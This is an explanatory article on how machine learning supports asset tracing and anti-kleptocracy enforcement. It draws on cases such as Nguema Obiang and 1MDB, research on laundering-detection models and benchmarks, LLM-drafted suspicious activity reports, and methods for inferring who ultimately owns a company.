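# Machine learning in asset tracing and anti-kleptocracy enforcement

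## What are asset tracing and anti-kleptocracy enforcement?

Kleptocracy is rule by people who use the state to enrich themselves and their associates. Asset tracing means finding property and linking it to a crime or to the person who controls it. In anti-kleptocracy enforcement, investigators, prosecutors and courts, often in a country far from the theft, look for what corrupt officials bought with public money, confiscate it, and try to return its value to the people who lost it. Practitioners use the term "asset recovery" for the whole process of tracing, freezing, confiscating and returning stolen property. Asset recovery became a central part of international cooperation when the United Nations Convention against Corruption was adopted in 2003, according to Transparency International's *A selection of emerging practices in asset freezing, tracing and confiscation*.

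An official who has stolen public money still has to make it usable. Money laundering means moving or converting criminal proceeds to hide where they came from or who controls them. A common tool is the shell company, which has no business of its own and exists to hold a bank account or a property. The natural person who ultimately owns or controls the company is its beneficial owner, though the official paperwork may name someone else. Setting up these arrangements usually takes an intermediary, meaning a lawyer, agent, accountant or wealth manager who creates or runs companies and trusts for clients. *Same Risk, Different Letterhead*, a commentary from the London security think tank RUSI, opens with the sale of a sanctioned oligarch's London house through an offshore company. The deal needs a formation agent to set up the company, a solicitor to transfer the house and an accountant to keep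 the books.

Governments have made banks and many intermediaries the first line of detection. These firms must know who their customers are and apply extra checks to politically exposed persons (PEPs), people who hold or have held a prominent public function. They report suspicions in a confidential suspicious activity report (SAR) to the national financial intelligence unit (FIU), the agency that receives and analyses such reports. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body, sets the standards for these measures and assesses how well countries meet them.

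### One case from theft to return

Teodorin Nguema Obiang is the vice president of Equatorial Guinea, an oil-producing central African state that his father has ruled since 1979. The US case against his property involved far less money than the most famous kleptocracy cases, but it includes every stage from the theft to the return of assets. *Bondi’s Dismantling of the Kleptocracy Team Threatens National Security* (Loeb, 2025) recounts the case from the perspective of the Justice Department team that brought it, where Loeb was a trial attorney from 2013 to 2015.

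Nguema Obiang first received logging rights from his father, and later control over the country's whole forestry sector. Prosecutors alleged that he demanded a personal fee from timber companies, made firms donate to supposed public service campaigns and kept the donations, and inflated government contracts to pocket the excess. His official salary was below $100,000 a year, but between 2000 and 2011 he spent more than $300 million on four continents. In the United States he bought a $30 million mansion in Malibu, a $38 million private jet, two dozen sports cars and more than $3 million of Michael Jackson memorabilia, including a crystal-studded glove from the "Bad" tour.

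Kleptocrats' money reaches such purchases through banks. Some officials open American accounts, while others send dollars between foreign shell companies through American banks. A US bank that becomes suspicious files a SAR with the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the American FIU, and it must also report all cash transactions above $10,000. Prosecutors can obtain these filings, ask FinCEN which institutions hold accounts for a named person, and seek intelligence from foreign FIUs through the Egmont Group, an international network of FIUs. Because SARs are confidential, outsiders can rarely tell what part a SAR played in a given case.

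Prosecutors then had to bring a theft in Africa under American law. US statutes make it a crime to hide the source or ownership of the proceeds of certain offences, or to put more than $10,000 of those proceeds into a single transaction, such as a bank transfer or the purchase of a house. These offences include bribing a foreign official and embezzling a foreign state's funds. According to Loeb, the government must show that someone broke the other country's law, identify the money stolen or the bribes paid, trace that money to or through the US financial system, and find an asset that still has value and that a court can seize.

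Charging Nguema Obiang himself would have been harder still. Heads of state may have immunity under international law, and a country is unlikely to extradite an official who still holds power there. The Justice Department therefore sued the property. In a civil forfeiture action, the government asks a court to take assets as the proceeds of crime without convicting their owner, a procedure known more widely as non-conviction-based confiscation. One of the two complaints lists the crystal-studded glove as its first defendant, and the other lists a Gulfstream jet. In the freezing stage, while such a suit is pending, the government can seize or restrain the assets so that their owner cannot sell or spend them. Ownership changes only when a court orders confiscation or the owner gives the property up.

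Civil forfeiture has critics in the United States, where police have used it against people with little means to fight back, such as a mother who lost her car because her son sold drugs from it. Loeb argues that kleptocracy cases are different because the owners are rich enough to contest them. This is a fair point about legal fees, but it does not settle how strong the evidence should be.

Nguema Obiang settled in 2014, so the allegations never went to trial in the US. He gave up nearly $30 million in assets, including the Malibu mansion. This was about a tenth of what he had spent. The US government later transferred $19.3 million of the forfeited money to the United Nations to buy 1.2 million doses of coronavirus vaccine for the people of Equatorial Guinea.

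In many kleptocracy cases, the robbed state sends a request under a mutual legal assistance treaty, asking the other country to gather evidence or seize assets that the robbed state has identified. Equatorial Guinea would not cooperate because the family under investigation ran the country. American investigators had to establish the details of a scheme more than a decade old, and witnesses might fear retribution.

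The largest case the team handled concerned 1Malaysia Development Berhad (1MDB), Malaysia's state investment fund. High-level officials and a businessman took more than $4.5 billion from it between 2009 and 2015 and bought luxury property in Beverly Hills, New York and London, a 300-foot yacht and paintings by Monet and Van Gogh. Some of the money financed the company that made *The Wolf of Wall Street*. US prosecutors filed 43 civil forfeiture actions seeking $1.7 billion. They recovered about $1.4 billion of it, according to Air Mail's *The View from Here*. Related prosecutions concerned Goldman Sachs's role in a conspiracy to pay bribes and divert money the fund had raised from bonds.

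### Where machine learning can enter

Loeb credits the tracing in these cases to lawyers with subpoenas, agents trained in forensic accounting, and contacts in other countries who were willing to share what they knew. Much of their work was searching and matching records, which software can help with. The Nguema Obiang case shows four places where it could be used.

At the earliest stage, a bank's transaction monitoring, its automated checking of payments for signs of laundering, might have picked out large transfers for the benefit of a man on a modest government salary. A program could also trace ownership through chains of companies to the person behind them. Entity resolution is the task of deciding whether two records refer to the same person, company or asset. The son's full name is Teodoro Nguema Obiang Mangue and the father's is Teodoro Obiang Nguema Mbasogo, and a system that confuses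 the two will attach one man's property to the other. The last task is to find the assets: the house in a land register, the jet in an aircraft register and the cars wherever their owner keeps them.

These uses apply mainly to the middle and end of Loeb's list of proofs, tracing money and finding property. Lawyers and witnesses still have to establish whether a minister broke Equatoguinean law. Transparency International reports that some authorities already use machine learning to search large collections of SARs and officials' asset declarations. These searches produce leads for investigators to pursue.

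Most of these systems are classifiers, programs that sort cases into categories, here "suspicious" and "not suspicious". They usually give each case a score and flag those above a chosen threshold. A classifier learns how to score cases from past examples and their correct answers, called training labels. Good labels are scarce because banks seldom learn whether a payment was laundering. Developers often use a substitute, such as whether an analyst decided to file a SAR. A model trained on such labels learns to predict analysts' judgments, including their mistaken suspicions and the kinds of laundering they tend to miss.

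A classifier's performance can be measured by its precision, the share of flagged cases that are correct, and its recall, the share of true cases that it flags. Suppose that 100 out of 100,000 payments are laundering, and that a system flags 1,000 payments, 80 of them correctly. Its recall is 80 percent, but its precision is only 8 percent, so 920 of the 1,000 alerts (cases passed to a human for review) concern innocent payments. Precision is low because laundering is rare, even though the system flagged fewer than one in a hundred of the honest payments. Lowering the threshold for flagging a payment would catch more of the 20 laundering payments that the system missed, but would normally add many more false alerts.

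Researchers often report a third figure, the AUC ("area under the curve"). It is the chance that the classifier gives a randomly chosen laundering payment a higher score than a randomly chosen honest one. A value of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, and 1.0 is perfect ranking. Because the AUC compares one payment of each kind, it does not reflect how rare laundering is, and a system with an excellent AUC can still produce more false alerts than its analysts can handle.

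In this field, a graph is a set of points joined by lines. The points might be people, companies, accounts and houses, and a line might represent a payment, a directorship or a shared address. An ordinary classifier could assess a shell company using only its age and turnover. A graph neural network also learns from the company's links, so it can flag the company as suspicious because of whom the company pays or who runs it.

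The newest tool is the LLM agent, a large language model that searches, reads and acts over several steps towards a goal. Given a politician's name, an agent might query a company register, read a filing, notice an unfamiliar co-director and then look for that person in property records, choosing each search based on what it has just found. Regulators in countries including Rwanda and Mexico are building agents that find scam websites and gather evidence for enforcement, according to the Global Coalition to Fight Financial Crime's report on an October 2026 summit, *Financial Crime Fighting in the Digital Age* (2026). It also describes financial intelligence units (FIUs) that cannot match the reports they receive across borders. Better software alone will not solve this problem if the law or mistrust keeps the records separate.

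### Two systems from 1995

In 1993 FinCEN began using a computer system to analyze banks' reports of large cash transactions. Ted Senator and colleagues described this system, the FinCEN Artificial Intelligence System, in 1995. It grouped the reports by the person, business or account involved, so that analysts could see a subject's whole pattern of dealing instead of separate forms. It then scored the subjects using rules written by experts, and analysts decided which were worth pursuing. Although the system did little learning from examples, its two main operations, linking records and ranking subjects for human review, are still the core of many current systems.

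The same year, the Office of Technology Assessment, then the US Congress's advisory body on technology, studied a more ambitious proposal to have computers screen all wire transfers for laundering, and largely rejected it. Americans made about 700,000 such transfers a day, nearly all of them legitimate. Each message carried little information, and nobody had a reliable profile of a laundering transfer. The office expected many false alarms and a serious loss of privacy. Later models can draw on far more data about each customer, which weakens the objection that messages carry too little information, but the rarity of laundering among honest payments is as much of an obstacle as it was then.

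### Who enforces now

For fifteen years the best-known specialist team was the Justice Department's Kleptocracy Asset Recovery Initiative, set up in 2010 to find the American assets of corrupt foreign officials and return them. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, the department added Task Force KleptoCapture, which, as VOA explains, targeted oligarchs close to Vladimir Putin and enforced sanctions. The initiative had to prove that property was the proceeds of corruption, whereas the task force could act on violations of sanctions and export controls.

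On 5 February 2025, her first day in office, Attorney General Pam Bondi disbanded both in a memo on drug cartels and transnational criminal organisations. Fortune (2025) reported that the lawyers would return to their previous posts and the money would go to fighting cartels. Bondi also told the department's money-laundering and asset-recovery section, the initiative's parent office, to prioritise cartels, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's client alert *US Attorney General Shifts Focus from White Collar Crime* (2025). In a letter of 28 February, Senator Sheldon Whitehouse asked her to reverse the decision and explain what would happen to pending cases (U.S. Senate, 2025).

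Federal prosecutors' offices can still bring kleptocracy cases. Loeb doubts that many will, because the work needs forensic accountants, knowledge of foreign law and relationships built over years, and because local offices face the same pressure to concentrate on cartels and immigration. Loeb could not recall any team case that involved a drug cartel. As a former member of the team, Loeb is not impartial, but later events give these judgements some support. In March 2026, *A Year Later* (Nephew, 2026) concluded that US anti-corruption enforcement had weakened, and blamed staffing cuts, reversals of sanctions and a pause in enforcing the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act, the American law against bribing foreign officials. The department does not appear to have re-formed either unit since.

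Britain has moved the other way. On 15 September 2026 the government launched an Anti-Money Laundering and Asset Recovery Strategy. The Home Office's *Hundreds of new officers to hunt down dirty money networks* (2026) promises 500 more officers for police forces, the National Crime Agency and the Crown Prosecution Service. The funding, £500 million over three years, comes from the economic crime levy, a charge on the private sector. EconoTimes' *UK Government Says It Launched Economic Crime Plan on Dec. 3* (2026) notes that some official documents put the total at £550 million or more. According to the same article, the strategy's other proposals include an International Asset Recovery Office, a single body to supervise compliance with anti-money-laundering rules, and a national financial intelligence service. Ministers speak of investing in "new intelligence capabilities" and "advanced technology"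 but give little detail about either. The Home Office had already committed to using artificial intelligence to speed up investigations in its Anti-Corruption Strategy of December 2025.

Kleptocracy is only one of the targets, and the Home Office presents the new officers chiefly as a force against organised crime, from drug trafficking to Russian laundering networks. But large corruption cases made up more than half of the £1.1 billion that British authorities froze in 2025/26, according to *Increasing asset recovery shows investment in tackling dirty money pays off* (Taylor, 2026), an analysis from the campaign group Spotlight on Corruption.

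The Economic Crime Plan followed on 3 December 2026 and brings the government's strategies on fraud, corruption and money laundering into one framework. *Economic Crime Plan launched* (Hanson, 2026), the minister's launch speech, contained little new on stolen public funds. The most relevant item is a review of asset ownership in the UK under Baroness Hodge, the government's Anti-Corruption Champion. Hanson also mentioned an enlarged Domestic Corruption Unit, better border controls against corrupt elites and those who help them, and a consultation on whether to pay people who report economic crime. He spent more time on fraud, including an Online Crime Centre, open since April, where government, police, intelligence agencies and companies share data.

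Spotlight on Corruption welcomed the UK's Economic Crime Plan but doubted the means of delivering it. Its *Civil society statement on the publication of the Economic Crime Plan* (2026) called for long-term funding from fines and seized assets, and for a date for an international summit on illicit finance that the government has twice postponed. The statement also reported that convictions of regulated professionals for failing to report suspected laundering have fallen to zero since 2013/14, and that the UK has only ever convicted one company of money laundering. Parliament is now debating a bill that would make the Financial Conduct Authority responsible for supervising the anti-money-laundering work of lawyers, accountants and company formation agents. FATF evaluated the old supervision arrangements in 2018, and RUSI's *Unfinished Business* (2026) counts their reform among the most significant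 tasks left from that evaluation. The UK now holds the FATF presidency and has made supervision one of its priorities in that role.

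## How does machine learning detect suspicious payments?

Banks have long monitored transactions with fixed rules, such as flagging every transfer above a set amount or every customer who pays more than a certain number of new recipients in a week. These alerts are easy for analysts to explain, but launderers who guess the threshold can stay below it. In smurfing, they split a large sum into small payments and move it through many people's accounts. Criminals recruit these account holders, known as money mules, with promises of quick cash, or hack their accounts. Deprez, Baesens and colleagues (2025), in *GARG-AML against Smurfing*, note that rules often total the payments between each pair of accounts separately, so a sum split among twenty mules can pass unnoticed.

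### From rules to learned scores

A supervised model replaces the fixed threshold with a score learned from labelled examples. The usual method in this field is gradient boosting, which builds hundreds of small decision trees, each a short series of yes-or-no questions about a payment or customer. Each new tree corrects some of the earlier trees' errors. Two widely used programs, LightGBM and XGBoost, work this way. A boosted model can learn that a large transfer is ordinary for an old business account but suspicious for one opened last week, without anyone writing that rule.

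In an early test on real bank data, Martin Jullum and colleagues trained a model on records from DNB, Norway's largest bank (*Detecting Money Laundering Transactions with Machine Learning*, 2020). The records included payments that nobody had investigated, alerts that investigators had cleared, and cases that the bank had reported to the authorities. The model estimated the chance that a new transaction should be reported. Developers had commonly left the cleared alerts or the uninvestigated payments out of training, and the study found that either omission could weaken the model. The model outperformed the bank's existing system, but the study measured success by agreement with the bank's own reporting decisions, and nobody knew how many of the reported customers had laundered money.

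In *Detecting Money Laundering in Rwandan Mobile Money*, Nahimana and Gaba (2026) compared rules with learned models on a synthetic dataset of 9.5 million payments, about one in a thousand of which were laundering. They trained the models on the earlier payments and tested them on the last 1.4 million. The features included the amount an account had moved in the past hour, day and week, and the number of people it had dealt with. A rule that flagged very large payments and certain cross-border ones caught 525 of about 1,700 laundering payments and raised 151,939 false alerts. LightGBM, one of the learned models, raised only 8 false alerts but caught 64 laundering payments, because the researchers had set its threshold so that about nine in ten alerts would be correct.

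Those results depend as much on the choice of threshold as on the method. Another figure from the study allows a fairer comparison. If analysts reviewed the 5 percent of payments that LightGBM scored highest, or about 71,000 payments, they would find 34 percent of the laundering. The rule found 31 percent with more than twice as many alerts. LightGBM is clearly better, but at that setting it still misses two-thirds of the laundering.

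Anomaly detectors do not need examples of laundering. They learn what ordinary activity looks like and score departures from it. An autoencoder, for instance, compresses a payment's features into a few numbers and then reconstructs the features from them. After training on ordinary payments, it reconstructs unusual ones badly, and the size of the error serves as the score. An isolation forest repeatedly divides the data at random and gives high scores to payments that become separated from the rest after only a few divisions.

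Neither anomaly detector did well in the Rwandan study. The autoencoder raised about 160 alerts, of which 43 were correct, and the isolation forest raised nearly 130, of which one was correct. Unusual behaviour is often innocent, and launderers try to look ordinary. However, the comparison favoured the supervised models because the same simulator had produced the training and test data. It also did not test whether anomaly detection can notice schemes that nobody has labelled yet, which is the method's main attraction.

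### What the shape of the payments reveals

Suppose that four people each send $9,000 to an account, H, on Monday, and that on Tuesday H sends $8,900 to each of four other people. No payment reaches $10,000, and each of the eight outside accounts took part in only one. The scheme becomes visible when a program calculates features for H:

- Its in-degree, the number of accounts that pay it, is 4.
- Its out-degree, the number of accounts it pays, is also 4.
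- It received $36,000 and sent on $35,600, or 98.9 percent.
- It held the money for about a day.
- If it normally receives $1,500 a week, its incoming payments have risen to 24 times their usual level.

*Extracting Money Laundering Transactions from Quasi-Temporal Graph Representation* (Tariq and Hassani, 2026) describes ExSTraQt, a system that extends this calculation along the chain. It treats the four payers as possible "dispensers" of dirty money, H as a "passthrough" and the recipients as "sinks". It follows the money from each account for up to five steps and measures how much continues and to how many accounts. One version joins two payments only if the second came after the first, since money cannot leave an account before it arrives.

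A payroll company would have almost the same figures as H, because it collects money from several employers and pays their staff the next day. Ye, Laxman and colleagues (2026) warn in *Blazing AML* that many honest accounts receive money from many payers or pay many recipients. Their system therefore counts suspicious payment patterns and passes the counts to a classifier, which weighs them with other information.

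Deprez and colleagues reduce the shape to one number, the GARG-AML score. In their basic example, a mirror image of the network around H, A pays B, C and D, and all three pay E. In a pure smurfing scheme, every intermediary pays the destination and the intermediaries do not pay one another. A's score is the share of possible links from intermediaries to the destination that exist, minus the same share for links among the intermediaries. Here that is 3/3 − 0/3 = 1, the maximum. If B and C also paid each other, as relatives might, the score would fall to 1 − 1/3, or about 0.67. With several destinations, the formula also subtracts for links among them. A second version accounts for the direction of payments, because smurfed money rarely flows back.

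The researchers inserted smurfing schemes into 66 simulated networks. When the schemes were separate from everyone else's payments, the basic score had an AUC of 0.88. When new mule accounts connected existing customers, the AUC fell to 0.76. When existing customers filled every role, it was 0.41, below the 0.5 expected from random guessing, because their ordinary payments hid the pattern. A decision tree that combined the score with information about neighbouring accounts raised the AUC in this last case to 0.74.

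### The AMLworld benchmark

Most recent comparisons use AMLworld, a collection of simulated payments that Erik Altman and colleagues at IBM released in 2023. Its simulator creates fictional people, companies and banks, and labels every laundering payment. Some of the laundering follows one of eight patterns, such as a cycle that returns money to its starting point. The six datasets vary in size. About one payment in 1,000 is laundering in three of them, and about one in 2,000 in the other three.

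Researchers usually report an F1 score, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is high only when both precision and recall are high. On the small high-laundering dataset, Ye and colleagues' boosted model scored 11.1 percent when given only the sending and receiving accounts for each payment. Adding counts of fan-ins and fan-outs raised the score to 23.2 percent, and adding degrees, cycles and smurfing patterns raised it to 46.6 percent. On the largest low-laundering dataset, the same additions raised it only from 5.4 to 17.8 percent. Their main advance was speed, since their program searched for some patterns hundreds of times faster than IBM's earlier software.

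### Message passing

People chose the features above because they already knew which shapes to look for. A graph neural network learns its own combinations through message passing. Each account starts with a list of numbers describing it, such as its average payment. In each round, the network recalculates every account's list from the lists of its neighbours. Shahbazi, Sasani and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable and Trustworthy AI for Anti-Money Laundering*, use this formula:

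*h*ᵢ (new) = σ( Σⱼ αᵢⱼ *W* *h*ⱼ )

Here *h*ⱼ is the list belonging to neighbour *j*, and *W* is a table of weights that the network adjusts during training. The number αᵢⱼ determines how much that neighbour counts, and these numbers add up to 1 across all neighbours. The function σ replaces negative values with zero. The new list is therefore roughly a weighted average of the neighbours' lists.

The record of one person H paid shows a single transfer of $8,900. After one round of message passing, that person's list includes information about H. After two rounds, it also includes information about the four payers, which H's list received in the first round. A classifier can then flag the transfer even though nothing in the recipient's own history is odd.

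Simple networks send messages only in the direction of the payment, so the recipients' lists reflect the payers, but the payers' lists contain nothing about where H sent the money. Developers correct this by sending messages both ways and marking each as forward or reverse, so the network can still distinguish someone who pays H from someone H pays.

A neural network that averages an account's incoming payments can treat ten payments from one customer the same as one payment from each of ten similar customers, although only the second case is a fan-in. One solution is port numbering, which gives each of an account's counterparties its own number so that the network can recognise several payments from the same source. According to Shahbazi and colleagues, an earlier study of AMLworld raised a network's F1 from 28.7 to 57.2 percent, mainly by adding reverse messages and port numbers.

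One experiment compared three neural networks to separate the effect of additions to their design from the effect of size. It used the small high-laundering dataset, with 5.1 million payments and 5,177 cases of laundering, and measured the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), roughly the average precision across all levels of recall. A small network scored 25.7 percent and a larger one 34.2 percent. A third, the same size as the second, scored 64.9 percent with two-way messages, a ranking of the payments at each account, and updates to its information about payments in every round. The ordinary AUC was between 97 and 98.2 percent for all three, so a bank comparing only that figure would have seen little difference.

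The third network also used a different loss function (the formula that penalises errors during training), which put more weight on hard cases. Some of the gain may have come from that change. XGBoost, with the same account and payment data but no message passing, scored 38.5, better than the larger plain network. *Tide* (van den Beukel, Rožanec and Varbanescu, 2026) gives a reason plain networks struggle. Standard message passing works best when linked accounts are alike, but launderers deal mostly with honest people, and averaging over honest neighbours dilutes the signs of crime.

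A model with well-chosen features can compete with the best neural networks. Tariq and Hassani, who ran everything on a laptop, tested their model on the small high-laundering dataset. Its F1 score was 48.0 percent with payment details alone and 76.9 percent after they added features of the community around each account. The full set of features raised the score to 78.8 percent.

| Method | What it uses | F1, small high-laundering set (%) | F1, small low-laundering set (%) |
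|---|---|---|---|
| BlazingAML | Boosted trees with pattern counts | 46.6 | 18.4 |
| MultiGNN | Graph neural network with two-way messages and port numbers | 68.2 | 33.1 |
| FraudGT | Graph transformer, a network built mainly on attention | 76.4 | 47.0 |
| ExSTraQt | Boosted trees with flow and community features | 80.9 | 45.1 |

The first row comes from Ye and colleagues. The others come from Tariq and Hassani, who took the results for competing methods from the original papers. The studies did not all divide the data in the same way, and BlazingAML's classifier had less information about each payment, so small differences in the table mean little.

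Every method does much worse where laundering is rarer. ExSTraQt's recall in the low-laundering sets is between 26 and 31 percent. Rarity is part of the explanation, but the kind of laundering also differs. A program that looks for patterns has less to find in the largest low-laundering set, where about 81 percent of laundering payments belong to none of the eight patterns, compared with 38 percent in the small high-laundering set, according to counts in Deprez and colleagues.

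### Where the labels come from

Convictions are too few and come too late to replace analysts' decisions as labels, and even confirmed reports can arrive months after the payment, as Nahimana and Gaba note. Banks also investigate only the customers their existing systems flag, and developers usually label everyone else as honest, including undetected launderers. A model trained on this data learns most about the kinds of laundering that the existing systems could already find.

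Public benchmarks use synthetic data because privacy law and competition between banks keep real transactions out of researchers' hands, and because a simulator's author knows exactly which payments are laundering. Other researchers can also repeat a test run on this data. A good score on AMLworld, IBM's synthetic benchmark, shows that a method can find the patterns IBM's researchers put into the data, but it doesn't show what share of real laundering the method would catch at a bank.

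Researchers who simulate a dataset also partly choose how difficult it is. van den Beukel and colleagues tested draft versions of their data on several detection models. They could disguise the laundering better if the models found it too easily, with an AUPRC above 90 percent, or make it more obvious if the models did no better than chance. On the finished datasets, the best models scored 78 and 85 percent. These scores are useful for ranking models but give little indication of how well the models would work at a bank.

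A model's advantage on simulated payments may shrink on real ones. On the small high-laundering AMLworld set, which is simulated, ExSTraQt beat MultiGNN by almost 11 points when both divided the data in the same proportions. Tariq and Hassani also tested ExSTraQt on real transfers of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, using labels for accounts involved in phishing, the theft of money or passwords through fake messages. Its lead over MultiGNN there was less than half a point. This is only a rough check, because phishing is not laundering.

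### A month of live alerts

Tests in working banks are rare. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe one at OCBC, the Singapore bank where they work, in *Detection, Attribution, Narration*. They built a LightGBM model to find money mules among the bank's customers, using 280 features calculated over periods of 7 to 180 days. These include the ratio of incoming to outgoing money, sudden jumps in activity, and links to customers whom the bank had already reported. Because the model uses these links, a mistaken suspicious activity report on one customer could raise the scores of others who deal with that customer.

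The labels came from police orders to seize funds and from analysts' decisions. They covered 1,680 mules and 496 customers whom analysts had cleared. Mules make up a much smaller share of real customers, so the team added unlabelled customers as presumed non-mules until there were five for every mule.

The system ran for one month, with three full-time analysts reviewing its alerts. The share of alerts that analysts confirmed as mules rose from 61 percent under the bank's previous rules, which produced five separate reports, to 89 percent with the model. Monthly alerts rose from 211 to 302. These figures imply that confirmed mules roughly doubled, from about 129 to 269 a month, while false alerts fell from about 82 to 33.

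This is better evidence than a benchmark score that a model can help a bank decide which accounts to review. But it is a before-and-after comparison rather than a randomised trial, so a change in the number or behaviour of mules could account for part of the gain. The paper also says analysts reviewed 100 cases a week, which does not quite fit with 302 alerts a month. "Confirmed" means an analyst judged the account to be a mule after seeing an alert that the model had ranked and explained. A persuasive explanation could raise the confirmation rate without making the alerts more accurate.

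The test provides less evidence about the mules that the model missed. In an earlier trial on past cases, the model found 82 percent of the mules, but that trial included only customers whom analysts had reviewed. The model scored 20,000 to 30,000 cases a week, and nobody checked most of them.

Each alert came with a written explanation. A method called SHAP divided the model's score into the contributions of individual features, and a large language model turned the ten largest into a short text. Zhang and colleagues tried three language models on 20 alerts. The best scored 4.2 out of 5 for factual accuracy, and the models occasionally overstated a feature's contribution tenfold. Analysts said the texts made alerts easier to assess than the team's original charts had, but the study did not measure how much time the texts saved.

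### Drafting suspicious activity reports

Once analysts decide a case is suspicious, someone has to write a suspicious activity report (SAR), including a narrative of who did what, when and how. FinCEN, the US financial intelligence unit, estimates that the last stages of this work take 25 to 315 minutes. In *Co-Investigator AI*, Naik, Dintakurthi and colleagues (2025) first tried giving case files directly to large language models. The drafts were reasonable for simple cases. In complicated cases, the models invented transactions and conversations even when instructed to add nothing, and checking the drafts took as much time as the models had saved.

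Their alternative divides the job among several LLM agents and conventional programs. One program masks personal details before any data goes to an outside language model. Classifiers suggest which crimes the case might involve, and a planning agent then starts specialist agents for topics such as payment speed or high-risk countries. Another agent drafts the narrative, and another checks its names, dates and amounts against the original records. A human investigator edits the result.

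Six investigators at a financial technology company rated the drafts from 1 to 5, giving average scores of 3.52 for completeness and 3.06 for efficiency. Naik and colleagues divided these scores by five and reported that the drafts were 70 percent complete and saved investigators about 61 percent of their time. By that method, even the lowest possible rating would count as a 20 percent time saving. The investigators found the drafts moderately helpful, but the ratings don't measure how many minutes the drafts saved or how many errors remained. No FIU judged whether the reports were more useful to it, which matters because faster drafting could simply produce more reports.

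### Why grand corruption is harder to detect than money mules

None of these studies reports how well its model detects stolen public funds. Performance is likely to be worse than for mules, partly because there are fewer examples to train on. OCBC alone could label 1,680 mules, who tend to behave alike because criminals use them for the same job. By contrast, the 43 forfeiture actions over 1MDB, the Malaysian state fund, all arose from one scheme, so a model trained on them would mostly learn the habits of the people behind it.

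The payments can also look legitimate. When Teodorin Nguema Obiang allegedly inflated government contracts in Equatorial Guinea, a bank would have seen a ministry paying a contractor. State bodies and state-owned firms often make large payments, so the amount would not stand out. If the bank asked questions, the ministry could produce a real, signed contract. The alleged theft was in the inflated price, and payment data do not include what an honest contractor would have charged.

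Professional intermediaries make detection harder. A law firm may hold many clients' money in one account, receiving money from many people and paying many others within days. Such an account always looks suspicious by the measures that expose H, so a useful model must learn not to flag it, and a corrupt official's money can then pass through with everyone else's. In the GARG-AML experiments, the basic score similarly failed when launderers used accounts that also had ordinary transactions.

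Suspicious payments are even harder to detect when they span many years and countries. OCBC's features cover at most the previous 180 days and the AMLworld datasets cover between 10 and 97 days, while Nguema Obiang's spending stretched over more than a decade and four continents. Each bank saw only its own part of that spending, a limitation that pooled monitoring is meant to overcome.

The extra checks on PEPs let a bank compare an official's spending with their public salary, which it cannot do with mules. But this works only if the bank knows that the official is behind the company named on the account.

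## Can machine learning reveal who really owns a company?

The company named on a bank account may belong to another company, which a corrupt official may own through several more. When the ownership records are complete, finding the person at the end of the chain is mostly arithmetic, and a computer can do it for millions of companies at once. Machine learning is used when records are missing or false, to estimate from other signs whether a company has a hidden owner and who it might be.

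### Stakes, votes and thresholds

Suppose a minister owns 60 percent of company A, and A owns 50 percent of company B. Multiplying along the chain gives the minister a 30 percent stake in B. But the minister controls half the votes in B, because a majority owner of A can decide how A votes. If a single rival holds the other half, each can block the other, but if it is split among hundreds of small shareholders, the minister will usually win. A court deciding how much of B's value to confiscate needs to know the minister's stake, while an investigator asking who could have told B to buy a yacht needs to know who controls the votes.

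Most anti-money-laundering laws treat people as beneficial owners if they hold at least 25 percent of a company, directly or through other companies, or control it in some other way. A minister can stay under that threshold by dividing the shares equally among five nominees, people who hold shares or directorships in their own names for someone else. Each nominee has 20 percent, so none has to be listed as a beneficial owner. With a 10 percent threshold, the minister would need eleven nominees, which is harder but still possible. The minister is still the beneficial owner under the law because the nominees follow the minister's orders, but a program that analyzes only shareholdings cannot detect that control.

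### Following long chains

Real ownership networks have many branches, and one person may reach the same company by several routes. Polovnikov, Pospelov and Skougarevskiy (2021), in *α-Indirect Control in Onion-like Networks*, propose a measure called α-ICON that adds up all the routes:

control = direct stake + α × (stakes through one company) + α² × (stakes through two companies) + …

The number α lies between 0 and 1 and sets how much distant holdings count. In the minister's case, α = 0 gives no control over B, α = 0.5 gives 15 percent, and α = 0.999 gives almost the full 30 percent.

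The formula also works for circular holdings, in which companies own parts of each other. Suppose A and B each own half of the other, and the minister owns the remaining half of A. The direct route gives the minister 25 percent of B. The next pass around the circle adds 6.25 percent, the one after that adds 1.56 percent, and the total approaches one third. If two companies owned each other entirely, every pass would add the same amount and the total would grow without limit. Setting α slightly below 1 makes each addition smaller than the last, so the total stays finite.

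The researchers applied α-ICON to the British register of people with significant control, which covered 4.2 million active companies. Their program removes the network layer by layer, starting with owners whom nobody owns and companies that own nothing. Only 517 companies remained, most of them in pairs that own each other. British law forbids a subsidiary to hold shares in its parent, so each case of circular ownership is worth checking, although some may be filing errors.

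Polovnikov and colleagues tested α-ICON using reports in which companies with securities traded in the United States list their subsidiaries. It ranked the true parent first for 96.1 percent of 1,007 British subsidiaries. An earlier measure of indirect control did so for about 89 percent, and one that considered only direct shareholders did so for 38.5 percent. But the researchers had dropped 355 of the 1,362 known links they started with because the British register showed no path between parent and subsidiary. Some companies may have misreported their owners, and some names may have been spelled differently in the two sets of records. Counting the dropped links as failures lowers α-ICON's success rate to about 71 percent.

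The test also used multinationals that had published their own ownership structures, and the right answer was a parent company rather than a hidden person. α-ICON also doesn't really measure voting power. Suppose one person owns 51 percent of A, which owns 60 percent of B, and another person owns the remaining 40 percent of B directly. The first person controls B but has a stake of only 30.6 percent, so α-ICON ranks the second person higher.

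A more basic limit is that the calculation stops at the last name on file. The second-largest holder in the British ranking was one person who controlled 1,392 companies, almost all directly. A tycoon, an agent who sets up companies for resale, and a professional nominee would all produce this pattern.

### Scoring suspicious structures

If the register may name the wrong person, a program can still ask whether the structure looks like one that someone built to hide an owner. Transcrime, a crime research centre at the Università Cattolica in Milan, developed such scores in an EU-funded project called DATACROS. Jofre, Bosisio and colleagues (2021), in *Money laundering and the detection of bad companies*, describe three of them, each running from 1 to 5:

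- Complexity is the number of steps between a company and its ultimate owners, compared with companies of similar size in the same industry. The comparison matters because mining and drug companies often have long chains for ordinary reasons.
- Secrecy is the share of people and companies in the chain that come from places on official blacklists and greylists.
- Unavailability is the share of chains that end in a trust, foundation, fiduciary or investment fund instead of a named person.

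The secrecy score reflects the political choices behind the lists it uses. The late 2019 lists included the Cayman Islands and the British Virgin Islands, but also Australia and Iceland, and left out Luxembourg, Cyprus and Malta. The unavailability score has a similar problem in the Netherlands, where 23.5 percent of companies received the highest score. Dutch businesses commonly hold shares through a kind of foundation called a *stichting*, and presumably most don't do so to hide a criminal.

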